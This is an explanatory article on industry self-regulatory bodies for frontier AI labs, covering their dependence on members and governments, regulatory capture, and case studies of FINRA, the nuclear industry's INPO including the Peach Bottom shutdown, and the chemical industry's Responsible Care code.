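# Self-regulatory bodies for AI labs and their independence from governments and members

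## What an industry body is and whom it can depend on

An industry body is an organisation through which competing companies act jointly, whether to lobby, write standards, test products or discipline one another. One that sets rules for its members and checks or enforces them is a self-regulatory organisation (SRO), whether or not the law gives it powers. Stockbrokers, nuclear plant operators and chemical makers all have one. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026), the three companies were exploring an SRO in September 2026, modelled on FINRA, the industry-funded regulator of American stockbrokers.

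An industry body is independent of its members if it can decide against the companies that fund or staff it. It is independent of government if it can decide against the wishes of the state that funds it, empowers it or could replace it. The two kinds of independence tend to conflict, because a body that can punish the companies paying for it usually gets that power from a government, and one without government backing usually has to keep its members happy.

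### Four kinds of body

A lobby argues its members' case to lawmakers and officials. Its members want it to be partial, so nobody expects independence from them.

A standards consortium writes shared specifications or builds shared tests, which companies adopt if they choose. MLCommons, an AI engineering consortium, is an example.

A self-regulator with legal powers is a private body to which the state has handed a public task (a "delegated function"), such as writing binding rules or certifying products. A company that defies the self-regulator risks losing the right to do business.

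An alliance founded by the state brings companies together around a government's agenda. Singapore and China both have such alliances in AI.

Real bodies mix these roles. In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox trace the American chemical industry's trade association to 1872, when a handful of sulphuric acid producers founded it to protect members from harmful government regulation. In 1989 the association adopted a safety and environmental code and made it a condition of membership. It became a self-regulator while remaining a lobby, and it had no legal power to make anyone comply.

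### What it takes to judge a model

A body that only publishes guidance can manage with a small secretariat, but one that judges frontier models needs much more. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and frontier labs are the companies that build them. The usual way to judge a model is an evaluation, a structured test of what it can do or how it behaves, such as whether it can help with a cyberattack. To run evaluations without relying on the developer, a body needs assessment capacity: staff who can design tests and interpret the results, computing power to run them, access to the model, and private tests whose questions the developer has never seen and so cannot have trained the model to answer.

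Evaluators can have different levels of access. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) lists what an evaluator may need beyond permission to send a model questions: training data, testing protocols, version records, pre-release error data, details of the safeguards, and interviews with the developer's staff. It uses Smith, McKenzie and Jones's phrase "reviewing assertions with a stamp on them" to describe the work of an evaluator who sees only what the developer chooses to show.

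The US government has some capacity of its own to test frontier models through the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). External auditors also check labs' models or controls and report on them. An industry body that lacks staff, computing power or tests must borrow them, most obviously from the labs or the state.

### Three channels of dependence

Money is the most visible source of dependence. Suppose two bodies each spend $20 million a year. The first has five members paying $4 million each. If one leaves, the body loses a fifth of its budget, and the other four must each pay another $1 million to fill the gap. The second has 3,000 members paying about $6,700 each, so 600 would have to leave together to cause the same loss. Staff at the first body can work out what losing a member would do to the budget before they fail its model, so a company could influence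 them without threatening to leave. A body for frontier labs would be much more like the first, and a lab that left would also take its models out of the body's reach.

Compulsory fees prevent members from threatening to withdraw funding by leaving, but they give the government power over the budget. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the auditors of American listed companies, is funded by fees that companies must pay by law. Kalkar and colleagues recommend it as a model for AI. Companies cannot cut off its funding, but the Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, oversees the board and its budget.

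Paying a body in advance makes it less dependent on its funder for a while. Meta set up an irrevocable trust, with an initial $130 million over six years, to fund the Oversight Board, which hears appeals against Meta's decisions on users' posts. Meta cannot take the money back, but the board still relies on the company to top up the trust.

Delegated power is the second channel. A self-regulator without it depends on its members' consent, because a company that dislikes a ruling can resign. Legal power removes that option but makes the self-regulator depend on the lawmakers and officials who granted it. American proposals for licensed AI evaluators would make this dependence direct. Kalkar and colleagues describe a federal discussion draft of June 2026 under which CAISI would license the organisations that assess frontier models for catastrophic risk, and an Ohio bill that would make such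 a licence revocable if the holder's independence is compromised or its methods become obsolete. The revocation clause would protect the public from an evaluator that has lost its independence, but an administration could also use it to remove one whose findings it dislikes. If the largest companies control a self-regulator's board, delegated power also gives them legal authority over smaller rivals that have no say in it.

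People and information make up the third channel, which is the hardest to see from outside. Kalkar and colleagues report that the pool of qualified evaluators is small and overlaps heavily with the labs' own staff and contractors. Many on both sides share social networks and similar ideas about which risks matter, so an evaluator can favour a lab without being paid to. Access to models has the same effect. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy note in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (2026) that companies grant access at their own discretion, under non-disclosure agreements and one release at a time. A body that embarrasses a lab may therefore get worse terms for the next release.

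Nguyen and colleagues also describe how an industry body could come under government control. A body with access to every lab's unreleased models would produce findings that are national security assets and targets for foreign spies. Government would have strong reasons to classify the work and control who does it. Nguyen and colleagues warn that the body could become a subsidiary of the intelligence services without the legal protections those services have. Even if all its money came from industry, it might be unable to publish its findings.

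### Why rivals regulate themselves, and why it fails

Companies that compete for customers have little wish to police one another. The threat of law usually brings them together, because a few bad performers can lead to regulation of everyone, and a shared code may persuade legislators to hold off. Governments can use this threat deliberately. Ayres and Braithwaite (1992) point out in *Responsive Regulation* that when regulators signal a move to harsher rules, they can often enlist industry associations to discipline the firms that put the whole industry at risk of them.

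Shared reputation works in a similar way. According to King and Lenox, polls in the 1980s found that most people did not distinguish individual chemical companies from the industry as a whole, so an accident at one plant damaged firms that had nothing to do with it. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that one AI developer's carelessness could likewise devastate the entire industry. It adds that if rivals bear most of the losses from a lab's accident, the lab has less reason to spend money preventing it.

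Industry bodies face a free-rider problem. Every firm benefits from the industry's good reputation, including firms that did nothing to earn it, so each is tempted to leave the expense to the others. The economist Mancur Olson argued that small groups suffer less from this, because one or two members may value the shared benefit enough to carry more than their share. There are few frontier labs, so they are better placed than most industries to overcome this problem, but they are less able to control outsiders. *Beyond Training* (2026) rates self-regulation without independent certification the weakest of four settings for governing AI models in use, because a self-regulator cannot reach a company that stays out, an organisation that runs a model on its own machines, or someone who modifies a model whose weights are freely available. According to the paper, accredited laboratories or independent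 auditors could raise that rating.

Firms can exploit a voluntary scheme by joining it as well as by staying out. Without a common code, each firm responds to public pressure in its own way, and a careful observer can learn something from the differences. Once they all display the same code, they look alike. King and Lenox call this a "smoke screen" and note that the worst performers gain most from it. After an accident, these firms can also cite their membership in court as evidence that they followed accepted practice. In the chemical programme, dirtier firms were more likely to take part. If nobody checks, members are also tempted to adopt the code on paper and skip the costly part.

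King and Lenox compare the chemical programme with self-regulation in nuclear power and hypothesize that self-regulation may need explicit sanctions administered by "informed outsiders". They should be outsiders so that rivalry and friendship do not decide the penalty, and they should be informed so that the firm cannot mislead them. In AI, being informed means having assessment capacity. Outsiders are needed partly because antitrust rules often restrict the penalties that competitors may jointly impose on one another. So an industry body that tries to depend less on its members often has to rely on the state, or on a third party whose own independence is then in question.

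### Capture, and a seat for the public

Handing enforcement to the state helps only if the state does not serve the industry. Regulatory capture means steering rules or rule-makers towards the interests of the regulated firms and away from the public's. The standard reference is George Stigler's 1971 article *The theory of economic regulation*, which argued that, as a rule, industry acquires regulation, and that regulation is "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, note that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article.

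Stigler's argument starts from the state's power to coerce. An industry can use that power to obtain subsidies, hold back substitutes for its products, fix prices and, above all, keep out newcomers. Stigler proposed that every industry with enough political power will try to keep newcomers out. The public pays for these favours but rarely fights them, because a rule that costs each voter a few dollars is not worth the time to study. The firms that gain from the rule have good reason to organise, lobby and fund campaigns. Stigler also conjectured that concentrated industries can invest more in this effort, since they have fewer firms to free-ride on it.

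He tested the idea on the weight limits that American states set for lorries in the early 1930s, when railways were losing freight to the roads. Limits were looser where farmers owned many lorries, where roads were good, and where rail journeys were long, which made lorries less of a threat to the railways. These three factors accounted for about half of the variation in the limits on four-wheeled lorries. Texas and Louisiana allowed loads of 14,000 pounds on lorries serving one railway station, but only 7,000 pounds on those serving two or more, which competed with the trains. His second test, on the licensing of occupations, gave much weaker results: more than half of the estimated effects were statistically insignificant. An essay in ProMarket, written fifty years after the article, puts overclaiming first among the article's faults and gives its famous thesis as the main example.

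Even a weaker version of the theory matters for AI, which has all three conditions that *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) says make capture more likely: rapid innovation, an information gap between industry and regulators, and concentrated resources. Stigler was writing about government agencies, which he thought industry eventually comes to control. Industry controls an SRO from the start, so if the state gives the SRO legal power, firms have no need to capture it. His point about newcomers also applies, since a testing requirement that a large lab can easily afford may keep a small one out of the market.

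Ayres and Braithwaite offered the best-known remedy, starting from a dilemma in a study of 96 Australian regulatory agencies. The agencies cooperated more with business when they oversaw few companies, dealt with a single industry, sent the same inspectors back to the same firms and recruited many inspectors from that industry. Such cooperation can solve problems that rules cannot, but the same conditions let inspectors and firms become too close. The usual precautions, such as rotating staff and narrowing their discretion, also destroy the cooperation. A body that oversees a handful of frontier labs with staff hired from those labs would meet all four conditions.

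Ayres and Braithwaite's answer, which they called tripartism, was to bring in a third party. A public-interest group would get all the information the regulator has, take part in negotiations between the regulator and the firm, and have the same right as the regulator to sue or prosecute. The group need not be selfless. A trade union could fill this role in workplace safety, and an association of car rental firms might fill it for car quality. Since firms can capture such groups too, rival groups must be able to compete for the role. Ayres and Braithwaite preferred this competition to an endless series of guardians, each overseeing the one before.

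Ayres and Braithwaite had no trial to cite, and their earlier article *Tripartism* (1991) describes the case as purely theoretical. *Self‐interest and responsive regulation*, a critique of their work, argues that they do not take the subtle influence of interest groups seriously enough and that their scheme is therefore unlikely to serve the general welfare any better. Industry bodies also tend to borrow only part of the scheme. A public member may have a seat on the board but neither the test results nor any right to go to court. Ayres and Braithwaite themselves held that tripartism fails where the weaker party lacks power and information of its own.

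### Five questions to ask of any body

An organisation's description of itself as independent settles very little. Its standing depends on arrangements that an outsider can usually look up:

1. Who pays? It matters how many payers there are, whether they can stop, and who approves the budget.
2. Who appoints? The companies, a government or the board itself may choose the directors and the chief executive, and whoever can dismiss them counts for as much as whoever chose them.
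3. Who can overrule? An agency, a court or a vote of the members may be able to block a rule or reverse a decision.
4. Who tests? If the developer runs the evaluations, or decides what the testers may see, the body is grading a report written by the company it is supposed to judge.
5. What happens to a member that fails? The penalty may be a private letter, publication, a fine, expulsion or a ban on releasing the model. Expulsion from a voluntary body saves the company its dues.

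## FINRA, the Wall Street self-regulator that AI labs take as their model

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private, not-for-profit corporation that regulates stockbrokers in the United States. It writes rules for brokerage firms, inspects them, sets exams for people who want to work in them, and punishes those who break its rules or federal securities law. It is not part of the government and takes no tax money, but it works under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that oversees the securities markets. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has named FINRA as a model for a body that would set standards for frontier AI.

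FINRA oversaw about 3,200 firms and 630,000 registered people in 2025, according to its *2025 Annual Financial Report* (2026). Its staff shrank that year from about 4,200 to about 3,700, largely through a voluntary buyout.

### From private club to compulsory membership

American brokers have regulated themselves since 1792, when a group of them signed the agreement that led to the New York Stock Exchange. Joining an exchange was voluntary, and brokers who disliked its rules could trade in coffee houses or on the street instead. Congress began regulating the industry in 1933. It soon added a system in which private associations would register with the SEC, write rules subject to the SEC's approval and enforce them against their own members. The National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD) formed in 1939 and merged with the New York Stock Exchange's regulatory arm in 2007 to create FINRA.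 The federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit recounts this history in its 2026 decision *Smith v. United States Securities and Exchange Commission* (published by FindLaw) and adds that no other national securities association has ever existed.

Since 1983, anyone who wants to run a securities business has had to join a registered exchange or association. Firms that deal with the public must join FINRA, and they cannot resign from it without leaving the business.

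In return, the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 requires an association to be able to enforce the law and its own rules, and to discipline its members and the people associated with them under a fair procedure. The act gives the SEC final authority over nearly all of this. The SEC can approve, reject or rewrite FINRA's rules and overturn its penalties. In serious cases, it can revoke FINRA's registration or remove its officers.

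### Who sits on the board and who pays

FINRA's board has 22 seats, none of them filled by the government. Eleven are for public governors, 10 are for industry governors and one is for the chief executive. The Exchange Act requires only one director from outside the industry, but FINRA's by-laws, in *Composition and Qualifications of the Board*, require public governors to outnumber industry ones. The member firms elect seven of the industry governors, three from small firms, one from a mid-size firm and three from large firms. The board appoints the other governors, including all the public ones, from names its nominating committee puts forward.

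A public governor cannot have a material business relationship with a brokerage firm, but past ties are allowed. The public governors FINRA lists include a former finance chief of the investment bank Piper Sandler, a retired technology chief of Morgan Stanley and two former directors of the SEC's Division of Trading and Markets. The board's chair, Scott Curtis, is an industry governor from the brokerage Raymond James. *FINRA Governance Review*, by PIABA, an association of lawyers who represent investors, argued that this kind of structure lets the industry exert "substantial control" over FINRA, even though the board then had 13 public governors. The public governors are a majority, but no group of investors chose them or can dismiss them. They do not closely match the independent public-interest group that Ayres and Braithwaite had in mind.

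The board also includes people from firms that FINRA has recently punished. FINRA fined the brokerage app Robinhood $26 million in 2025 for failures in supervision and anti-money-laundering controls, according to Chief Investment Officer's *FINRA Enforcement Cases Fell in 2025, While Settlement Volume Rose*. Dan Gallagher, Robinhood's chief legal officer and a former SEC commissioner, joined FINRA's board as an industry governor in 2026. Governors do not routinely decide disciplinary cases, but they approve the budget and the rules.

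Most of the money comes from the firms. FINRA's *2026 Annual Budget Summary* (2026) projects revenue of $1,623 million and operating expenses of $1,224 million:

| Source of revenue, 2026 budget | $ million |
|---|---|
| Regulatory fees from member firms | 1,089 |
| Charges for services such as registration and exams | 420 |
| Services for exchanges and other regulators | 114 |

The regulatory fees average about $340,000 a firm. They rise with a firm's revenue, trading volume and number of brokers, so the biggest firms pay far more than the average. In *FINRA returns US$100 million to members, 17 months after announcing fee hike*, Barnes (2026) puts the annual minimum at $1,200. FINRA's board sets the fees but must file every change with the SEC, which publishes it for comment.

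FINRA also had about $2.3 billion in reserves at the end of 2025, more than a year's spending. The money originally came from the sale of the Nasdaq stock market, which the NASD had owned. With these reserves, FINRA could survive a bad year or a dispute with its largest payers. It has recently collected more than it needed, and it returned $50 million to members in 2025 and another $100 million in March 2026.

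FINRA's budget assumes that it will collect no fines, because a regulator that depended on fines for income would have a reason to impose more of them. Its board may spend fines only on listed purposes, such as new technology, training and investor education. But this separation is partly a matter of accounting. FINRA's *Report on Use of 2025 Fine Monies* lists $84.9 million of qualifying spending in 2025, of which fines covered $74.2 million and reserves and surplus revenue covered the rest. Without the fines, FINRA would have had to draw more on its own funds or do less.

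The money lets FINRA check firms without taking their word. In 2025 it carried out 970 routine examinations of member firms and more than 6,500 examinations or investigations prompted by a specific concern. Its computers processed an average of 885 billion market events a day to look for manipulation. Firms cannot negotiate over access, because FINRA's rules require them to hand over records and testimony, and a broker who refuses can be permanently barred from the industry. FINRA bases its pay on what financial companies pay, since it recruits from them and loses staff to them. Its chief executive, Robert Cook, received $3.6 million in salary and bonus in 2026.

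### How a rule becomes binding

A new rule starts with FINRA's staff and goes to the board. In December 2025, for example, the board approved three rule proposals that came from feedback on an effort to modernise the rulebook. FINRA may then ask its members and the public for comments and revise the text. Next it files the proposal with the SEC, which publishes it in the Federal Register, takes comments and decides whether the rule is consistent with the Exchange Act. With few exceptions, a rule can't take effect until the SEC approves it.

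Even changes to FINRA's internal arrangements go through this process. After the 2007 merger, the by-laws of one subsidiary, FINRA Regulation, still did not match the new parent's, and FINRA wanted the two boards to have a similar make-up. It filed the proposed change on March 27, 2009, and the Federal Register (2009) published a notice on April 8. The SEC approved the change on May 21, eight weeks after the filing, in its *Order Approving Proposed Rule Change Relating to the FINRA Regulation Board Composition* (2009). Most private corporations can change a subsidiary's board without outside approval. When FINRA proposed a comparable change for its arbitration arm the following year, the SEC (2010) received one comment and approved it.

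Rules that cost members money take longer to adopt. In May 2019 FINRA asked for comments on a plan to make firms with unusually bad disciplinary records set money aside to pay customers who won claims against them. It filed the proposal with the SEC in November 2020, and the SEC approved it in July 2021. Rule 4111 took effect at the start of 2022, more than two and a half years after FINRA first asked for comments.

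### One case, from hearing panel to federal court

Eric Smith was the majority owner of a financial company in Troy, Michigan, with a subsidiary that was a member of FINRA. He never registered with FINRA himself. In 2015, when his company was short of cash, he raised $130,000 from four investors. He gave them documents that falsely stated that the company had already earned half of a $1 million consulting fee and did not mention the hundreds of thousands of dollars it owed to earlier investors.

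According to the SEC's *In the Matter of the Application of Eric S. Smith* (2024), a routine FINRA examination in 2015 and customer complaints led to an investigation, and FINRA's enforcement department filed charges in August 2017. After an eight-day hearing, a FINRA panel ruled against Smith in January 2019. It barred him from working with any member firm and ordered him and the subsidiary to repay the investors. Industry representatives can sit on such panels.

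Smith appealed to the National Adjudicatory Council, FINRA's internal appeals body, which has members from inside and outside the industry. In FINRA's *Department of Enforcement vs. Eric S. Smith* (2020), the council upheld the bar and the repayment order. It also raised the panel's penalties for his failure to register, but did not impose them because he was already barred.

He then appealed to the SEC, which reviews the record independently. The SEC upheld FINRA's decision in August 2024, three years and ten months after he filed the appeal. But it set aside some of FINRA's findings and reduced the penalties in *In the Matter of the Application of Thomas J. Lykos, Jr* (2025), which concerned help on a qualification exam.

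Smith argued in the Sixth Circuit that a private body could not discipline someone who had never joined it. The court rejected this in June 2026, because the Exchange Act covers anyone who controls a member firm. *6th Circ. Won't Rehear Mark Cuban-Backed FINRA Challenge* (Bantz, 2026) reports that the court refused a rehearing the next month. By then almost nine years had passed since the charges.

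FINRA cannot go to court to collect a fine and depends on the SEC to do so. It can enforce a bar from the industry without the SEC's help, because member firms may not employ a barred person. An appeal to the SEC suspends most FINRA penalties but not a bar or an expulsion, so if the SEC is slow, a barred person can be out of work for years before anyone in government has looked at the case.

### The record

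FINRA uses its most severe penalties much more often against individuals than against firms. In 2025 it barred 187 people and suspended 235, but suspended only four firms and expelled one. The figures in FINRA's *Key Statistics* add up to 19 firms expelled and 1,102 people barred over the previous five years. FINRA also ordered $17.1 million in repayments to customers in 2025.

FINRA's count of new disciplinary actions fell from 808 in 2020 to 730 in 2024. ThinkAdvisor (2026) reports that the law firm Eversheds Sutherland found 431 actions in 2025, down from 552 in 2024, in FINRA's monthly disciplinary reports, news releases and databases. The firm's totals are lower partly because FINRA's own count includes minor violations and cases it handles for exchanges. Neither count shows whether brokers are behaving better or FINRA is investigating less, and FINRA cautions that formal actions exclude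 the many matters it resolves informally.

Small firms appear to have faced more of FINRA's enforcement. Lawyers quoted in InvestmentNews' *Small B-Ds still get plenty of FINRA's ire* calculated that formal actions against small firms rose by more than 90% after 2020, and those against large firms fell by about 32%. FINRA may be going easier on large firms, but small firms may also have broken more rules, which the calculation does not adjust for.

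The best evidence on misconduct comes from *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (2019), by the economists Egan, Matvos and Seru. They used FINRA's public database, BrokerCheck, to follow every registered financial adviser in the United States from 2005 to 2015, about 1.2 million people. They defined misconduct to include settled customer complaints, penalties from regulators and dismissals after allegations. About 7% of advisers had a record of misconduct, and at some large firms more than 15% did. Past offenders were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct.

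Egan and his co-authors also found that about half of offenders lost their jobs after misconduct, but 44% of those found another in the industry within a year, often at firms that already employed many offenders. Most offenders therefore stayed in an industry that FINRA had the power to remove them from. Egan and his co-authors concluded that some firms specialise in misconduct and sell to unsophisticated customers. The study cannot show how much misconduct there would be without FINRA, because there is no comparable group of American brokers outside its reach. Some settled complaints will also have been unfounded.

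FINRA's own economists, Qureshi and Sokobin, had reached a compatible result in 2015. Using the same kind of information, they rated brokers by risk and found that the riskiest fifth accounted for more than half of the harm to investors. FINRA could therefore identify many of the dangerous brokers in advance. It responded in part with Rule 4111, which made it more expensive for firms to employ many of them.

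When Bernard Madoff's fraud collapsed in December 2008, his customers' statements showed about $65 billion that did not exist. Madoff had chaired Nasdaq when the NASD owned it, and the NASD and then FINRA had inspected his brokerage firm for decades. Critics said the industry body had gone easy on one of its own leaders. Stephen Luparello, then FINRA's interim chief executive and now a public governor on its board, told Congress that Madoff had run the fraud through his investment advisory business, which FINRA had no authority to inspect. A special committee of FINRA's board agreed in 2009 that FINRA lacked this authority, but found that examiners had come across facts they should, with hindsight, have pursued.

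The SEC, which did have authority over Madoff's advisory business, also missed the fraud. Its inspector general found that it had received six substantive complaints about Madoff since 1992 but had never confirmed with an outside party that his trades took place. The case is therefore weak evidence that a government agency would have done better. It shows that a self-regulator with thousands of staff can miss an enormous fraud if part of the business lies outside its powers.

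Firms now complain about FINRA at least as often as investors do. An outside review in June 2026 recommended changes to make FINRA's enforcement more transparent, consistent and efficient, according to Morgan Lewis' *Securities Enforcement Roundup June 2026*. Law360's *FINRA Report Signals Quicker, Clearer Enforcement Ahead* reports that FINRA appears open to the changes.

### How much power a private body may hold

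Under the private nondelegation doctrine, American courts limit the power that Congress can give to private bodies. The doctrine allows a private body to help a government agency as long as the agency is in charge. It goes back to two Supreme Court cases about coal. In 1936 the Court struck down a law that let a majority of coal producers set wages and hours for the rest. In 1940 it upheld a new law under which producers proposed prices and a government commission decided whether to accept them.

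In 2022 FINRA penalised Alpine Securities, a small brokerage firm, and ordered it to stop certain practices. It later accused Alpine of ignoring the order and began a fast-track proceeding to expel it. Alpine sued, arguing that FINRA was either a private body with too much government power or a government body whose officers had not been properly appointed. The case reached the federal appeals court in Washington.

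In the D.C. Circuit's *Alpine Securities Corporation v. Financial Industry Regulatory Authority* (2024), two of the three judges gave Alpine a narrow victory, ruling that FINRA could continue its proceeding but could not put an expulsion into effect until the SEC had reviewed it. An expelled firm must stop trading at once and may be out of business before the SEC takes up its appeal. Sidley's *Securities Enforcement and Regulatory Update* (2024) explains that the court thought Alpine would probably succeed in showing that expulsion without prior review was unconstitutional. The court did not stop FINRA from imposing other penalties before the SEC reviews them. The third judge, Justin Walker, would have gone much further, because he thought FINRA acts unconstitutionally whenever it enforces federal law without the SEC's approval at the start.

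The ruling concerned a temporary injunction, so it left most of the constitutional questions open. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2025. Venable's *Supreme Court Denies Certiorari to Decide FINRA Authority* (2025) concluded from this that FINRA is likely to survive for the foreseeable future, but that some of its actions need meaningful government oversight.

Other courts have reasoned similarly. In 2022 the appeals court for the Fifth Circuit struck down a law that let a private authority write national rules for horse racing, because the Federal Trade Commission could not change those rules. Congress gave the commission that power within weeks, and the same court later accepted the rule-writing but still objected to the authority's power to enforce. Appeals courts disagreed about enforcement, and in 2025 the Supreme Court sent the cases back for reconsideration. That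 June it had already upheld a telephone subsidy scheme with a private administrator, because the Federal Communications Commission made the final decisions. Courts expect an agency to have more control over a private body when that body has more power over companies, and the agency may have to act before the body can expel a company.

This creates a problem for FINRA, as Smith's appeal showed. He too had argued at first that FINRA held too much power for a private body. FINRA answered that it acts only as an "aid" to the SEC and is subordinate to it, and Smith dropped the argument. But if the SEC is the real judge, the constitutional limits on the SEC apply. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court had held that people are entitled to a jury when the SEC seeks to fine them for fraud. The Sixth Circuit could not decide whether this covered Smith, because he had not raised it with the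 SEC, but two of the three judges thought he "may well have been entitled" to a jury trial.

FINRA and the SEC replied that brokers have disciplined one another since the 1790s, and that a firm accepts FINRA's procedures when it joins. Judge Eric Murphy doubted this because early brokers could trade without joining an exchange, but brokers since 1983 have had no such choice. Compulsory membership gives FINRA most of its power over firms, but also makes it harder to argue that they agreed to its judgment. The third judge, Rachel Bloomekatz, thought the court should not have discussed the jury question at all.

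Two more penalised brokers are challenging FINRA's enforcement powers. The New Civil Liberties Alliance, which campaigns against the power of government agencies, supports one whose case took ten years to reach a court. Its *NCLA Asks Fourth Circuit to Shutter FINRA's Illegal 'Private' Enforcement Regime* (2026) argues that the SEC has almost no involvement while FINRA investigates and prosecutes. *Justices Urged To Hear Case Targeting FINRA Enforcement* (Corso, 2026) reports that the other broker asked the Supreme Court in October 2026 to hear a challenge to FINRA's in-house fines. If these brokers win, FINRA may have to submit more of its cases to the SEC in advance or leave some of them to the courts.

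FINRA could fine Robinhood $26 million because Robinhood could not resign without giving up its brokerage business. With some 3,200 firms paying fees and more than a year's spending in reserve, FINRA did not need to worry about losing one of them. If Robinhood had refused to pay, the SEC could have gone to court to make it pay. The SEC's supervision is also FINRA's main defence when firms challenge its powers as unconstitutional. An AI body that copied FINRA's board and rulebook but had a handful of voluntary members and no agency above it would need another way to make them obey, as the nuclear industry's self-regulator did.

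## Self-regulation without legal powers in nuclear power and chemicals

Two other American industries built self-regulators without the legal powers that FINRA has. The owners of nuclear power stations founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, and the chemical industry's trade association adopted a code called Responsible Care ten years later. INPO became a demanding inspector that executives had reason to fear. Members of Responsible Care did not cut pollution faster than companies that stayed out.

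### How INPO inspects a plant

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A presidential commission concluded that meeting the government's safety rules was not enough. It told the industry to "set and police its own standards of excellence", according to *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), a report by Congress's audit agency, the GAO. The NRC is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal agency that licenses reactors and can shut them down.

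The utilities set up INPO that December and pay for it. According to the NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report*, its board is made up of utility executives, advised by a council of 9 to 15 people, mostly from outside the nuclear industry. This structure gives INPO very little formal independence from its members. But in another account published by the NRC, which puts its membership at 27, INPO says the utilities deliberately gave it the authority to pressure any one of them.

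INPO describes its current methods in its part of the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, published in May 2026. In a full review, 18 to 25 experts, some on loan from other utilities, visit the plant and examine operations, maintenance, engineering, radiation protection, training and fire safety. They also watch the operating crews handle simulated emergencies. In addition, they judge the managers' performance, which government rules rarely cover. Full reviews alternate with visits by smaller teams, so INPO visits each plant about every two years.

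The team gives the plant an overall grade from 1 (best) to 5 and presents its findings to the utility's chief executive at an exit meeting. It often adds subjective comments about problems that have not yet affected performance. Since 2014 INPO has also monitored plants between visits, with one staff member following about six stations. INPO gives less attention to plants with good records and more to those that worry it, which may need a recovery plan drawn up with INPO's help.

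### Where the pressure comes from

INPO shows its grades to the chief executives of all the utilities at a private meeting but does not publish them. An executive whose plant has done badly must face colleagues who know that an accident there could damage the whole industry. Members can also compare their plants with everyone else's through INPO's data service, as an INPO manager explains in the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026).

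A poor grade can also cost money. The utilities' own insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), which covers damage to plants and the cost of replacement power when a reactor is out of action, receives INPO's evaluations and considers the grades when it sets premiums. Devanney, who writes a blog on nuclear power, argues that a plant outside INPO would find it almost impossible to get insurance. If he is right, membership is effectively compulsory. He adds that American liability law makes all operators share the cost of an accident at any plant, which gives them a reason to want strict inspections.

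INPO's agreements with the NRC have no legal force. NRC's *Updated Memorandum of Agreement* (2010) records their most recent renewal that year. In 1991, according to GAO, NRC inspectors stationed at each plant had to read INPO's reports and check that the utility had told the NRC about any serious safety problem. They could not keep copies or use the reports as a basis for regulatory action. A utility could therefore admit weaknesses to INPO without giving the government grounds to act against it, but it still had to report hazards when the law required it.

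INPO can go to the NRC as a last resort. King and Lenox wrote in 2000 that INPO had twice chosen to show the NRC its assessment of a plant. In one case, the NRC inspected the plant itself and ordered a shutdown.

### Peach Bottom

The best-documented case of INPO pressing a member is Peach Bottom, a two-reactor station in Pennsylvania run by Philadelphia Electric. INPO's president, Zack Pate, described the history in a January 1988 letter to the utility's board. The utility's president, Austin, forwarded the letter to the NRC (Austin, 1988).

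INPO's evaluators found in December 1984 that the plant's performance was declining and told the chief executive. They returned early, in December 1985, and rated it 5. Pate wrote to the chief executive that standards were "unacceptably low". The company's managers were defensive at the exit meeting, so Pate wrote again, and INPO sent a small team to check on progress. In April 1986, Pate met the two top executives privately after operators mishandled the control rods that regulate the reaction.

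The government had noticed similar problems. In June 1986 the NRC fined the company $200,000 for a series of errors by operators and criticised their complacency. INPO found some improvement that October and raised the grade to 4.

Neither body yet knew about the most serious problem, which was that operators were sleeping at work. In late 1986 the company had hired six engineers from General Electric to work alongside the operators and make them more professional. The engineers saw misconduct on shift and complained to the company's managers without success, so they went to the NRC. On March 31, 1987, the NRC ordered the plant to shut down because of the sleeping.

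INPO then formed a panel of five industry advisers at the chief executive's request. The company sent its recovery plan to the NRC without properly consulting the panel. In August Pate told a committee of the company's board that the company had not changed its approach to running reactors and that any improvements were unlikely to last. INPO graded the plant 5 again in September.

In December the company refused to let INPO see the records of its internal investigation. Pate insisted that a safety organisation had a right to the facts, and the chief operating officer agreed to let one INPO manager read them at headquarters. In the interviews, witnesses described operators playing video games and having paper-ball fights in the control room, and one occasion when everyone in the room was asleep.

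Pate's letter to the board followed a month later. He called the operators' behaviour "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation" but mainly blamed senior managers, none of whom appeared to have lost a job over it. He asked the company to send copies to its insurer, the plant's co-owners and the heads of the NRC, and the letter soon became public. Austin resigned on February 3, according to the campaign group Three Mile Island Alert. By April the company had a new chief executive, who told the NRC that the shutdown had been necessary, according to the agency's summary of the meeting (NRC, 1988).

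The NRC allowed the plant to restart in April 1989. The shutdown had cost the company about $250 million in plant modifications, replacement power and its share of a record $1.25 million fine, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping*.

INPO had identified bad management at Peach Bottom more than two years before the shutdown, and its experts understood the causes well. But according to Pate's chronology, the warnings before the shutdown went to the company's top executives, and he did not brief the board until five months after the plant closed. Private grades and meetings did not change the behavior of executives who were determined to ignore them. INPO's criticism became much more dangerous to those executives once the NRC had closed the plant and the board needed to know whom to blame.

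### How much credit INPO deserves

The main study of INPO, Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), draws on well over a hundred interviews. It describes appalling safety practices before Three Mile Island and a dramatic improvement afterwards, with INPO as a powerful force behind it. The title refers to how an accident at one utility would affect them all. King and Lenox point out that Rees also thought INPO worked under unusual conditions. It had few members, government regulation limited the competition between them, and the NRC stood behind it as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet".

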